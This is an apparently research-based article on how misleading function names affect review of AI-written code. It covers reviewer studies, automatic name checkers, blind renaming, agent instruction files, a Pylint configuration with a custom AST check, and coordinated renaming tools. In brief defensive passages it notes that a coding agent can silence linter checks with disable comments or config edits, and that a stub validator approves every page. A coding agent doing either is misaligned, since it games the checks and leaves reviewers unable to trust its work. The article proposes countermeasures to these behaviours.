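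If reviewers act as they say, c should be lower for AI-written code, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. But they were thinking about code they knew came from an AI. A reviewer can be suspicious of AI-written code in general and still read a particular function less carefully when its names are sensible, perhaps without noticing.

People's stated trust can also be a poor guide to what they approve. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), 34 participants used an AI tool that recommended accepting or rejecting changes. Fuller explanations raised their stated trust in the tool, but this trust did not correlate with following its advice. The group with the fullest explanations reported the highest trust but rejected the advice more often.

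Records of real reviews are also hard to interpret. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) sorted the defects that human reviewers pointed out. Logical defects made up 9% of them in agent-written code and 16% in human-written code. The share may be lower for agents because plausible code hides faulty logic from reviewers, or because agents make fewer logical mistakes or more mistakes of other kinds. Nobody can tell which from the review comments alone, because the comments don't include the defects that reviewers missed.

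### Names and reputation

The author's reputation complicates any comparison of well-named and badly named code in real projects. Experienced developers tend to choose longer names, and reviewers often know who wrote the code, so they may approve well-named code because they trust its author.

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) shows that information about the author can change how people judge identical code. In the study, 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code, with labels that randomly described the author as junior or very senior, and as having used AI or not. The engineers rated the code lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it was labelled as a junior's work. The AI label made no detectable difference. This may be because AI use is common at Microsoft,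 where nearly all participants used it to write code. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment with 385 participants, also found no clear effect of labelling a suggested change as human or AI.

If a senior job title can make the same code seem more readable, readability ratings partly measure the reviewer's opinion of the author. Good names might also make an unknown author seem competent and the rest of the code seem safe. Butler and colleagues did not test this, because they did not vary the names or ask for approval decisions. They did find that seniority made no difference to how many comments the engineers left, so a label can change people's opinion of code without changing how much they find to criticise.

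### How good names could help reviewers

There is also a good case that fluent names help reviewers check the most important parts of the code more carefully. Reviewers have limited time, and working out what `a` and `b` hold leaves less of it for checking edge cases. In experiments by Hofmeister and colleagues and by Schankin and colleagues, developers found defects faster with descriptive names. Singh and colleagues found that people accepted more incorrect suggestions when the code was more complex. This fits the idea that hard reading uses up attention, although better names don't simplify the logic itself.

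Participants in the defect-finding experiments, however, knew that they were looking for a defect, so they had no reason to stop when the code looked fine. In most real reviews, nobody knows whether there is anything to find, and the hypothesis predicts that plausible names will make reviewers stop early. The experiments therefore suggest that good names help reviewers find defects, but provide almost no evidence about how names affect reviewers' willingness to approve code.

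A specific name also gives the reviewer something to check. A reader who knows how Python sets work can see that the code of `remove_duplicates_keep_order` does not keep the order. If the same function were called `clean_list`, its code would not contradict its name, and the reviewer would have to remember the requirement from the task description. A specific name helps in this way only if the reviewer reads the function's body.

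Even a greater willingness to approve changes is not always a mistake. If 20 of 100 changes are defective, the more willing reviewer in the first table approves 4 more defective changes than the original reviewer but rejects 8 fewer correct ones. This is better overall only if a missed defect does less than twice as much harm as a needless rejection. If only 5 of the 100 are defective, the more willing reviewer approves 1 more defective change and rejects 9 or 10 fewer correct ones, which is better overall unless a missed defect does more than about nine times as much harm as a needless rejection.

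Reviewers are right to be more lenient with well-named code if such code has fewer defects. That may be a reasonable assumption about code written by people, since a programmer who is careful with names may be careful with the rest. It is riskier with language models, which produce fluent names whether or not the code works. Reviewers who learned the habit on human code may therefore trust AI-written code too much because of its names. This seems the most convincing argument that plausible names create false confidence, though it is still an argument and not a finding.

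### An experiment that would decide

Researchers could test all of this by changing only the names. They would take realistic code changes, half correct and half with a known defect, and make several versions of each by renaming identifiers without altering behaviour. One version could have fluent names chosen by a model, another the plainer names of an ordinary programmer, and a third neutral placeholders. The comments, formatting, types, tests and information about the author would stay the same. Reviewers would not know how many of the changes were defective, and each would see no more than one version of any change.

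The three accounts predict different results for fluent names:

| Effect of fluent names | Defective code rejected | Correct code rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve more readily | Less often | Less often | Same | Higher |
| Reviewers find it harder to see defects | Less often | As often or more | Lower | Varies |
| Reviewers have more attention for defects | More often | As often or less | Higher | Varies |

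The experiment would need to account for reviewers who reject code because of its names. Asking for better names than `var1` is sensible, but those rejections would make reviewers look stricter about placeholders and make fluent names look dangerous by comparison. Reviewers should therefore report separately whether the code does what the task requires, and identify the line containing any defect they think they have found.

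A further comparison could separate the effect of a fluent name from that of a false one. If the task asks for a function that removes duplicates and keeps the order, code that loses the order could be called either `remove_duplicates` or `remove_duplicates_keep_order`. Both names are fluent, but only the second is false. If reviewers miss the defect equally often under both names, the false claim in the second is not what misleads them. Some reviewers should also work under time pressure, when they are most likely to rely on names.

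The experiment would be feasible. Starting from the original reviewer's rates, researchers would need about 370 reviews of defective code and 370 of correct code for each kind of name to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.2 in c. Comparing two kinds would take about 1,500 reviews, fewer than the 1,788 that Butler and colleagues collected. Detecting a change of 0.2 in d′ would take about four times as many reviews as detecting one in c.

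## Checking a name against the code automatically

An automatic name checker reads a program and flags names that may conflict with the code. Its precision is the share of its flags that are correct, its recall is the share of bad names it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of good names it flags. The simplest checkers use only a function's name and declared types, while more complex ones also use its body.

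### Comparing words with types

Peruma and colleagues built IDEAL, a free tool for Java and C# that looks for the 17 catalogued antipatterns and two more. It splits each name into words, works out their grammar and compares them with the declared type. For example, a method whose name starts with "get" must return something, and one that starts with "is" must return true or false. A few rules also check whether the method's body contains a condition. IDEAL then lists the names that break a rule, with the rule each one breaks.

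The researchers ran IDEAL on four open-source programs, including Jenkins and PowerShell. It produced 13,740 flags, and they checked 2,019 of them by hand. The table shows some of the rules.

| Rule broken | Flags | Precision in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Get-method returns nothing | 260 | 100% |
| Yes-or-no method name, other type | 45 | 100% |
| Singular variable name, holds a collection | 3,359 | 99.6% |
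| Plural variable name, holds one thing | 5,506 | 94.4% |
| Plural get-method, does not return a collection | 827 | 80.5% |
| Conversion method returns nothing | 271 | 43.0% |
| Name or comment mentions a condition that the code lacks | 912 | 42.7% |

Peruma and colleagues report an average precision of 75% across the 19 rules, weighted equally. The rules that raised the most flags were also among the most accurate, so weighting each rule by its number of flags gives an average of about 88%.

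A flag counts as correct if the name breaks the rule, even if the name doesn't mislead anyone. For example, IDEAL produced 853 flags for test methods whose names start with "test", and all the flags in the sample counted as correct.

Many of the false alarms came from types that IDEAL did not recognise. The `EnvVars` type in Jenkins holds a collection of settings, but IDEAL did not treat it as one, so it flagged `getEnvironmentVariables2` for returning a single thing. A team can prevent such errors by listing its own collection types. Errors about opposites are harder to prevent. IDEAL flagged `GetCompletionResult`, which returns a `CompletionResult`, because its dictionary lists "get" and "result" as opposites.

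These rules also depend on reading a name's grammar correctly. In `setBit`, "set" is a verb, but in `bitSet` it is a noun. *SCALAR* (Newman, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool trained to label the grammatical role of each word in an identifier. It labelled 82% of the test words correctly, compared with 61% for a general-purpose tool, which had no label for a noun that describes another noun, like "bit" in `bitSet`. If its mistakes were independent, SCALAR would label every word correctly in about 55% of three-word names. Many rules need only the first or last word, so labelling mistakes would affect them less often.

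Like the detector by Arnaoudova and colleagues, IDEAL would pass a Java version of `get_user`, because the user is in a database and the name matches no attribute. If the name did match an attribute, IDEAL might flag the method, since its published rule does not exempt methods that create a missing value. The faulty `remove_duplicates_keep_order` would pass too, because it takes a list and returns a list, and its type does not specify order.

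### Learning what usually goes with a verb

Høst and Østvold derive their rules from existing code. Their checker reduces a compiled Java method to 30 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it returns true or false, contains a loop or creates an object. It also turns the method's name into a general phrase, so `containsField` becomes "contains" followed by anything.

The researchers worked out what was normal for each phrase from about 1.09 million methods in 100 Java programs and libraries. They used only phrases that occurred in at least half of the programs and covered at least 100 methods. For a phrase *p* and an attribute *a*, they calculated:

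frequency(*a*, *p*) = methods named *p* that have *a* / all methods named *p*

They then ranked the phrases by this frequency. If a phrase is in the lowest 2.5% for an attribute, the checker calls the attribute "inappropriate" for a method with that name. Between 2.5% and 5%, it suggests that the programmer reconsider. The same limits apply at the top of the ranking, where the checker flags methods that lack the attribute because nearly all methods with such names have it.

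`containsField` breaks three of these rules because it does not return true or false, it returns an object, and its name includes the type of that object. The checker then searches for phrases that programmers have used for methods with the same attributes, and its first suggestion is "find" followed by a type.

Sometimes the checker flags a good name because the code is wrong. An `equals` method should report whether two objects are equal. The checker flagged one in JXTA, a networking library, because it creates a new object, which `equals` methods rarely do. The method converts the other object to text, builds a new object from the text and compares against that. As a result, it can report that an object equals a piece of text, even though the text's own `equals` method reports that they differ. The checker found no better name, which makes sense because renaming the method would not fix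 the bug.

In most of the programs, the checker flagged no more than about 2% of the methods its rules covered. Høst and Østvold examined 50 flags chosen at random and judged 15 to be false alarms. With such a small sample, the true share of false alarms could be from about 19% to 44%. Most of the false alarms were slightly complicated get-methods or methods that also wrote to a log.

The method detects unusual code, which is only a rough guide to misleading names. JUnit, a testing tool, had a high rate of 3.5%, although its programmers are known to care about naming. Høst and Østvold suspect that the checker flagged names because these programmers tried to improve on common habits. The checker also can't flag a bad habit that most programmers share.

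`get_user` could easily pass the check. The checker would record that the method creates an object, but none of the 30 attributes covers database changes, so it would treat `database.save(user)` like any other call. It would flag the method only if get-methods rarely create objects, and Høst and Østvold say that get-methods are surprisingly varied.

### Predicting the name from the body

Later checkers use neural networks, which learn from examples without a list of attributes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested five of these checkers on Java code in *Deep Learning Based Identification of Inconsistent Method Names* (2025).

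One of the five tools, IRMCC, searches a large collection of existing methods. It finds the method with the most similar body and the method with the most similar name, and flags the name being checked if those two methods' names start with different words. The other four tools generate a new name for the body and count how many words it shares with the existing name. They flag the existing name if the overlap is below a limit, which Wang and colleagues set at between 85% and 90%. Since most method names have fewer than five words, a single different word usually gets the name flagged.

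Earlier tests had used equal numbers of good and bad names. Wang and colleagues built a more realistic set from the histories of 430 well-maintained projects. To find bad names, they looked for methods that a programmer had renamed without changing the body, and took the old names as candidates. They then checked these by hand and removed those where the new name corrected spelling, format and the like, which left 2,443 bad names. For good names, they took 1,296,743 methods that had not changed for a long time, or about 531 for every bad name.

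| Checker | Precision, equal numbers | Precision, realistic numbers | Bad names flagged | Good names flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMCC | 54.4% | 0.3% | 70.0% | 58.3% |
| CAN | 54.5% | 0.3% | 96.2% | 80.5% |
| MNire | 56.4% | 0.3% | 92.0% | 71.0% |
| Cognac | 53.3% | 0.5% | 93.3% | 81.3% |
| GTNM | 55.1% | 0.4% | 83.7% | 65.9% |

The checkers flagged about the same share of bad names in both tests. Precision fell sharply because they also flag most good names, and the realistic set has far more of those. Even the earlier scores were poor, since a checker that flagged every name would be right 50% of the time on a set with equal numbers of good and bad names. *How are We Detecting Inconsistent Method Names?* (2023) tested checkers on names that programmers had disputed in code review and found that they did about as well as random guessing, again because they flagged too many good names.

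The realistic set probably understates GTNM's precision. Wang and colleagues checked 383 of the names labelled good by hand and disagreed with the label for 17 of them, or 4.4%. If that share holds for the whole set, it contains more than 57,000 bad names mislabelled as good, over 20 times as many as are labelled bad. If GTNM catches these at the same rate as the ones labelled bad, its precision would be about 6%, still hardly better than the roughly 4.6% expected from picking methods at random.

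Developers of active projects accepted 73 of the 100 renamings proposed to them in the IRMCC study. This is hard to reconcile with a precision of 6% unless the proposals were better than the checker's typical output.

"Bad" is also a broad category here. In 34% of the cases, the programmer had only replaced an accurate but vague name with a more specific one, for example by changing `getAddress` to `getDestinationAddress`.

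Wang and colleagues also examined why the checkers fail. IRMCC often retrieved unrelated code. In one case, the closest match it found for a method that removes a lock was a method that creates a row of buttons. Even when the retrieved code did the same job, its name could differ for no important reason, as with `shutdown` and `close`, which both closed a connection. The checkers that write names have a similar problem with synonyms, because a count of shared words treats "accept" and "receive" as completely different even though they can mean the same thing.

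All five checkers worked best on short, simple methods. In a sample of 383 methods, IRMCC gave the correct result for 53% of those without conditions or loops, but only 11% of those with loops. Programmers need a checker least for one-line methods, which they can read at a glance.

GTNM's misses are the most relevant to `get_user`. In another sample, it missed 18 of 332 bad names, and 16 of those 18 lacked a detail that the developers later added. For example, one method returns a connection factory, creating it first if necessary. The developers had renamed it from `getConnectionFactory` to `getOrCreateConnectionFactory`, but GTNM also generated `getConnectionFactory`, so it didn't flag the old name. A checker trained on programmers' names can learn to leave out the same details they do.

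### Asking a language model directly

A general-purpose language model can read a function and give an opinion on its name. Larsen, Wong and Peruma (2025) tried this in *Exploring Large Language Models for Analyzing and Improving Method Names*, using Python functions from scientific notebooks, which mix code with results. Four models labelled the grammar of each name and either accepted it or suggested a better one. Of the 691 functions, the researchers analysed the 496 for which all four models gave a usable answer.

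| Model | Grammar labels that matched people's | Names left unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.1% | 65.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 45.4% | 32.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 39.3% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.7% | 7.1% |

The models disagreed widely about which names needed changing, and all four gave the same final name for only 16% of the functions. If each suggestion counted as a flag, Gemini would flag about a third of the names and Llama nearly all of them. Many suggestions were matters of style, such as changing `square` to `calculate_square` or replacing "get" with "extract" or "retrieve", as several models did. Others may have corrected real problems, as when DeepSeek changed `update` to `train_model`. The study's results can't separate the two kinds, because the models were asked about grammar and good practice and there was no record of which names were false.

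A model asked to improve a name will usually find something to improve, so a checker needs to ask a narrower question. *CCISolver* (2025), a tool for finding comments that conflict with code, has a prompt that would be easy to adapt. It tells the model to ignore spelling mistakes and unclear wording, and to report a comment only if it factually contradicts the return type, the method's first line or the logic. It also gives one example of a consistent comment and three of inconsistent ones. *DocPrism* (2025), which compares documentation with code, has the model locate the conflicting passages and explain the conflict, which a reviewer can check much faster than a bare yes or no.

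No published study appears to have measured how well current language models detect false function names. In 2025, Wang and colleagues knew of no checker that used a language model, but they expected one to do better than the five checkers they tested. That seems likely, since current models are far better at working out what code does than a network that counts shared words.

The main danger is that the name influences how the model reads the code, even if the prompt warns against it. Such warnings only partly helped in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, and they failed in Guzmán Lorenzo's tests on scrambled code. A checker also cannot rely on the model's confidence to decide which flags to discard. Le and colleagues found that when names were misleading, predictions made with similar confidence could differ a lot in accuracy.

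### Blind renaming

Blind renaming deals with this by hiding the name while a model reads the code. The procedure has four steps:

1. Replace the function's name with a placeholder such as `func0`, and remove any comments that give the name away.
2. Give the code to a fresh model, which has not seen the name or the original task. Ask what the function returns, what it changes and what it does in unusual cases, with the line of code that supports each answer.
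3. Give the real name and this description to another fresh model. Have it list what a caller would expect from the name, and mark each expectation as confirmed, contradicted or not covered.
4. Flag the contradictions, and send any important expectation that the description does not cover back for a closer look at the code.

The method is called blind *renaming* because the first model could also propose its own name, which is useful as a suggested correction. But comparing the two names word by word would run into the synonym problem again. *REFORGE* (Koller and Schmidt, 2026), which tested how well seven models could name functions in compiled programs, points out that a suitable name scores zero on word overlap if it shares no words with the original. A description can also include details that a short name would leave out.

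Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure. Liu and colleagues came closest. They hid function names and had models summarise the code before naming it. They mention that predicted names could help verify existing ones, but they measured only how good the predicted names were.

For `get_user`, the first model would see this:

```python
def func0(id):
    user = database.find(id)
    if user is None:
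        user = User(id)
        database.save(user)
    return user
```

A competent model would probably answer that the function looks up a user by number, that it creates and saves a new user if it finds none, and that it always returns a user. The second model would then compare this with the name:

| Expectation from `get_user(42)` | Description of the code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It returns one user | Always returns a user | Confirmed |
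| The number determines which user | Looks up the user by number | Confirmed |
| It leaves stored data unchanged | Saves a new user if none exists | Contradicted |
| The caller learns if there is no such user | Returns the new user | Contradicted |

The checker would flag the name, cite `database.save(user)` and perhaps suggest `find_or_create_user`.

This works because the whole story is in six lines. Suppose a programmer moves those lines into another function and leaves this:

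```python
def get_user(id):
    return accounts.resolve(id)
```

The first model now has only the name `resolve` to work from. It might reasonably infer that the function looks up an account, and the checker would then pass `get_user` because of another misleading name. To prevent this, the checker has to include the code of the functions that `get_user` calls, and perhaps of the functions they call. It could also hide every name in the code, but then `database.save` becomes something like `a.b`, and the model can no longer infer that the line changes stored data. A sensible compromise is to hide the project's own names, show the code they refer to, and keep the names of well-known libraries.

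The description may also leave out the important part, as a one-sentence summary did in the study by Liu and colleagues when it turned `loadOrGetClass` into `getClassLoader`. Asking separately about results, changes and unusual cases should help, but a model describing `remove_duplicates_keep_order` could still mention the removal of duplicates and not the order. This is why the last step is to check the code for any expectations the description didn't cover. Asking whether the function keeps the order reveals part of the name, but the first description is already recorded by then.

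The second model can make mistakes too. It might treat "gets the user, creating one if necessary" as close enough to `get_user`, as GTNM in effect did with the connection factory. It might also flag `get_user` in a project where every get-function creates missing records and the whole team knows it. Giving the model the project's naming conventions would prevent the second mistake, but could also lead it to accept names that will confuse newcomers.

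Blind renaming also won't find names that are true but uninformative, such as `process_data`, because code rarely contradicts a name that vague. And it doesn't show whether to correct the name or the code. Changing `remove_duplicates_keep_order` to `remove_duplicates` would clear the flag but leave the user without the ordering they asked for.

### How many flags would be right

Even a fairly accurate checker can produce mostly false alarms, because most names are good. Suppose that a project has 10,000 functions and 2% of their names are misleading. A checker has 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate. (These figures are invented.)

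| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading names | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Good names | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 1,140 flags are right, a precision of 14%. If a programmer needs two minutes per flag, the whole list takes 38 hours, or about 14 minutes for each misleading name found. Many programmers would stop well before the end of the list.

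In general, if *b* is the share of names that are misleading, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

By this formula, reducing false alarms would improve precision much more than raising recall. Perfect recall would raise precision only from 14% to 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% would raise it to 62%. Half the flags would be right at a false-alarm rate of about 1.6%. This is a good reason to flag only clear contradictions and leave questions of style to other tools.

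A second check can remove many of the false alarms. If another checker with the same accuracy examined the 1,140 flags and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, it would keep 128 correct flags and 98 false ones, for a precision of 57%. It would also lose 32 misleading names that the first checker found. Running the same model twice would help less, because it would tend to repeat its mistakes.

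Running the code provides a more independent check. For `get_user`, a test could start with an empty database:

```python
assert database.count() == 0
get_user(42)
assert database.count() == 0
```

The last line fails, which proves that the call added a record. A model could write such a test for each flag about a result or a change to stored data, and a person would then review only the flags that the tests confirm or leave unresolved.

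It also helps to check only functions whose body has just been changed but whose name has not, because those names are more likely to be false. If 10% of 500 such functions have misleading names, the original checker would raise 85 flags, 40 of them correct, which is a precision of 47%. The programmer who made the edit also still remembers what it was for.

A team can estimate its checker's precision by examining a random sample of flags. Recall is harder to measure. In the example, only 40 of the 8,860 unflagged names are misleading, so a person would have to read more than 200 functions on average to find one. Planting some false names and counting how many the checker flags would be quicker. These names should resemble mistakes that occur in practice. A function called `even_odd_count` that calculates an average is probably too easy to catch. Shortening an accurate name such as `find_or_create_user`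 to `find_user` would be a better test.

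## Making coding agents follow naming rules

A team can influence the names an agent writes at three points: before it writes, while it writes and before anyone merges the result.

| When | Means | What it can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Before writing | Instruction files, glossaries, example code | Nothing, but it can make good names likelier |
| During writing | Linters whose errors return to the agent | Format, banned words, simple links between a name and its code |
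| Before merging | Automatic checks that block the merge | The same rules, even if the agent ignored them, plus tests |
| Before merging | Human review | Whether the name suits the project and will mislead its readers |

### What instruction files say about names

Zarzycki (2026, *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*) counted instruction files in 22,854 popular and active GitHub projects in October 2026. Of these projects, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in their main folder. An estimated 74.4% of those had at least one rule about code conventions and quality, a category that includes much more than naming. Among files with rules on writing tests, 10.3% had a requirement for the tests' names, descriptions or comments. The figures about rules are rough because language models sorted the rules by subject, and a human reviewer agreed with them only about half the time.

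Naming seems to take up little space in agents' instruction files. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, sorted 7,310 rules from 83 projects built with AI programming editors. About 400 of the rules (5.57%) covered naming or formatting. Their example of such a rule is to write constants in capitals, which concerns only format. *Agent READMEs* (2025), a study of 2,303 instruction files, suggests that the files contain a lot about how to build working code and less about how to build it well.

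A glossary that lists one word for each concept in the project, for example "customer, never client", is also useful. Agents can learn the same word choices from example code, and Li and colleagues' experiment with examples is a good reason to choose code with accurate names.

### Whether agents obey, and what the files cost

In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) used a model to turn the instructions in real projects into small scripts that test whether a commit follows them. They could check 2,053 instructions against agents' commits this way. On average, an instruction was followed in 59.8% of the commits it applied to, but agents followed 54.4% of the instructions every time and never followed 37.3%.

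Half of the instructions applied to three commits or fewer, which makes such extremes likely. But among instructions with at least five commits, 86% were still at one extreme or the other. Some of the "never" cases may come from faulty scripts. The researchers checked 94 scripts by hand and found that 27 did not test the instruction correctly, most often because they treated an example as a literal requirement. If a file said to name event handlers "like `handleClick`", such a script might reject `handleSubmit`. None of the study's 19 categories covers naming alone.

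Code can also comply with a rule that had no influence on it. Cai and colleagues compared up to five commits before and after each of 160 rules was added or changed. Compliance rose from 49% to 72% overall, but only from 70% to 77% for naming and formatting rules, which most of the code already followed. Voria and colleagues had no such baseline, so their 59.8% can't be used to tell how much the instruction files affected the code.

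McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, avoided this problem by telling Claude Code to begin every function with `// @tracked`, a comment that appeared in none of the 1,669 functions written without the instruction. Across 1,650 sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, McMillan found no detectable effect on compliance from the length of the configuration file (25 to 500 lines), the position of the instruction, the number of files or a contradictory instruction elsewhere.

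The odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each further function the agent wrote. If an agent obeyed 90% of the time on its first function, a steady decline at that rate would lower compliance to about 80% by the fifteenth. The real decline was uneven, and much of it came in the first three or four functions. Adding a comment takes no judgement, so agents may do worse on a rule that names must be accurate.

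Studies disagree about whether instruction files make agents more expensive to run. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues in which the files raised the cost of running the agent by over 20% without significantly improving its success. Voria and colleagues cite a study by Lulla and colleagues in which an AGENTS.md file was associated with 28.6% less running time and 16.6% fewer tokens, the units of text that users pay for. Both results are for whole files, so they are weak evidence about the cost of a few lines on naming.

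Gloaguen and colleagues also found that agents use a tool far more often if the file mentions it. An instruction to run a naming linter may therefore help more than a page of format rules. Cai and colleagues recommend leaving formatting to linters and using the file for things a linter cannot check.

### A naming linter and its limits

Pylint is a widely used linter for Python. A team could put these lines in its configuration file:

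```ini
[BASIC]
function-naming-style=snake_case
argument-naming-style=snake_case
class-naming-style=PascalCase
bad-names=foo,tmp,data
bad-names-rgxs=.*client.*
```

The first three settings set the format of function, parameter and class names. The fourth bans three uninformative names. The last enforces the glossary by rejecting any name that contains "client". It would also reject `http_client`, where "client" means a program that contacts a server, so the team would have to list such names as exceptions.

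If an agent writes `def getUser(id):`, Pylint reports:

```text
users.py:1:0: C0103: Function name "getUser" doesn't conform to
snake_case naming style (invalid-name)
```

The software that runs the agent can call Pylint after every edit and pass this message back to the model, which then corrects the name. This suits agents because they are better at fixing code that fails a check than at noticing mistakes that cause no failure. The check works as well on the fifteenth function as on the first.

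The corrected name, `get_user`, still misdescribes the function. Pylint only compares the name with a pattern and doesn't check what the function does, so `get_user` would pass even if the function deleted users.

A team can write its own check of function bodies. The script below reports any function whose name suggests it reads data but whose body calls an operation that usually changes stored data.

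```python
import ast, sys

READING = ("get_", "is_", "has_", "count_")
WRITING = {"save", "insert", "delete"}
failed = False

for path in sys.argv[1:]:
    for f in ast.walk(ast.parse(open(path).read())):
        if isinstance(f, ast.FunctionDef) and f.name.startswith(READING):
            for call in ast.walk(f):
                if (isinstance(call, ast.Call)
                        and getattr(call.func, "attr", "") in WRITING):
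                    print(f"{path}:{call.lineno}: {f.name} calls {call.func.attr}")
                    failed = True
sys.exit(failed)
```

For the six-line `get_user`, the check prints `users.py:5: get_user calls save`. It will also flag a harmless function that inserts an item into a temporary list, and miss a `get_user` that calls another function to do the saving. But it runs quickly and catches a kind of false name that format rules cannot.

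### Rules that concern truth

An instruction file can contain rules about truth too. They might look like this:

```markdown
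## Names
- When you finish or edit a function, write down what it returns,
  what it changes and what it does if nothing is found. If the name
  suggests otherwise, rename the function.
- Use get, is, has and count only for functions that change no
  stored data. Otherwise name the change: create, save, delete, send.
- If a function is unfinished, start its name with stub_ and make it
  raise an error.
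```

The first rule makes the agent recheck the name after writing the body, since it may have chosen the name before writing any code. The rule asks for a written description because just telling a model to check its names failed in Guzmán Lorenzo's tests. Because the agent has already seen the name, a stronger version has a separate model choose a new name without seeing the original. Many projects could add the rule to their existing verification instructions, since Zarzycki found that about half of the instruction sets tell the agent to verify its work before declaring it done.

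Applied to `get_user`, the description would mention the saving. The second rule then requires a verb for it, so the function becomes `find_or_create_user`. The agent also has to update `user_exists`, which called it:

```python
def user_exists(id):
    return find_or_create_user(id) is not None
```

The new name makes the mistake in `user_exists` easy to see. The real solution is to split the function:

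```python
def find_user(id):
    return database.find(id)

def find_or_create_user(id):
    user = find_user(id)
    if user is None:
        user = User(id)
        database.save(user)
    return user

def user_exists(id):
    return find_user(id) is not None
```

The third rule deals with functions like the HTML validator in Mahmud and colleagues' study, which had no working code and approved every page. Naming it `stub_validate_html` would make it hard to mistake for a finished function, and having it raise an error would stop the program from treating pages as valid. An automatic check can also block merges of any code that contains a name starting with `stub_`. The rule depends on the agent admitting that the function is unfinished.

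### Letting fixed rules write the name

For some code, a program can derive the name from what the code does. *Generating REST API Tests With Descriptive Names* (Garrett, Galeotti and colleagues, 2025) does this for tests of web services. Their tool, EvoMaster, generates tests that send requests to a service and check the replies. It used to name these tests `test0`, `test1` and so on.

One of their rule sets joins the type of request, the address and the result. A test that requests `/news` and checks that the reply is an empty list would get a name like `test_3_getOnNews_ReturnsEmptyList`. The researchers compared eight ways of naming tests, some rule-based and some using language models, in two surveys with up to 39 people. Respondents rated the clearest names from fixed rules on par with those from Gemini and GPT-4o, and significantly better than those from GPT-3.5.

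Four users at the carmaker Volkswagen then tried the winning rules on 74 tests of their own services and considered the rules a significant improvement over numbered names, which are a weak baseline.

The surveys measured how clear the names were, but the method also helps make them accurate. If the rules take "returns empty list" from the test's own assertion, the name cannot describe a check that the test lacks. The name can still go out of date if somebody edits the test later, unless the program regenerates the name. It also describes only what the test expects, so if the service should have returned three articles, the name will contain the same error as the assertion.

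This works because tests of web services have a regular structure. Similar rules would probably work for other repetitive code, such as functions that convert one format to another, but no short list of rules could cover `find_or_create_user` and every other function in a large program.

### Checks before merging

The project's server should run the linter and the custom script again before anyone merges the agent's work. The agent may have skipped them, and as Voria and colleagues point out, the code doesn't show whether an agent followed the instruction "run the linter". An agent can also silence Pylint by adding a comment such as `# pylint: disable=invalid-name` or editing the configuration. The server should therefore use its own copy of the settings and report any new comments that disable checks.

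Human reviewers can then spend their time on the names that automatic checks cannot settle. Projects differ on whether reviewers should check names and style. Among files with rules on code review, Zarzycki found that 7.0% included an instruction to check style, naming, formatting or readability, while 7.7% included an instruction not to. Telling reviewers to ignore format makes sense if a linter handles it, but the rule should classify a false name as a fault in the code, not a matter of style.

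### What a rename costs

Renaming `get_user` to `find_or_create_user` means changing every call to it. A code editor can do this across a project in one step, but it may miss the name in comments, documentation and strings that the program uses to look up functions. The change can also conflict with colleagues' unmerged work.

Programs outside the project are a bigger problem, because nobody on the team can edit them. If other companies call `get_user`, their software will fail when the name disappears. The usual solution is to keep the old name for a while and have it issue a warning:

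```python
import warnings

def get_user(id):
    warnings.warn("get_user can create users; call find_user or "
                  "find_or_create_user", DeprecationWarning, stacklevel=2)
    return find_or_create_user(id)
```

This keeps the misleading name in use for months or years, but programmers at least know about it. Renaming a function is easiest before it is merged, when hardly anything depends on it, which is a good reason to check an agent's names immediately instead of planning a clean-up later.

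One rename often calls for others. If a team renames `CustomerAccount` to `ClientAccount`, it probably also wants to rename `processCustomerProfile`, which an editor's rename command will not change. In *Propagating Developer Intent through Agentic Coordinated Refactoring*, Bellur, Ullah and colleagues (2026) examined 249,000 renames in 100 Java projects and found that 57% happened together with related ones. A typical group had five renames in four files. Thirty developers who had recently made such changes reported spending an average of 34 minutes on them.

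### Coordinated renaming by several agents

Bellur and colleagues built CoRenameAgent, a tool that divides its work among three agents. It starts when a developer renames one thing, as in a real change to the data-processing system Flink, where "join hint" became "query hint".

1. The first agent infers a general pattern from this rename, here "join" to "query".
2. The second agent looks for names in the same file that fit the pattern, and the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion. The programming editor carries out the accepted ones, so every use changes and the code still compiles.
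3. If the developer rejects a suggestion, the first agent adds a condition to the pattern, such as "leave public methods alone".
4. The third agent searches for other files that need the change and passes them to the second.

The Flink developers had made 24 renames, which affected 39 files. CoRenameAgent found 19 of the renames, while Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, given only a prompt, found six.

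The researchers also tested the tool on 1,573 renames that developers had made since May 2025. In the table, precision and recall are calculated with the developers' renames as the correct answers, and F1 is high only if both are high.

| Tool and model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini with a single prompt | 46% | 17% | 25% |
| OpenCode with o4-mini | 10% | 43% | 16% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 73% | 41% |
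| CoRenameAgent with Qwen3.6 | 42% | 40% | 41% |
| CoRenameAgent with o4-mini | 45% | 53% | 48.5% |

The general coding agents OpenCode and Codex tended to rename too much. In one case OpenCode replaced "doc" with "document" throughout a project and made more than 3,700 unnecessary renames.

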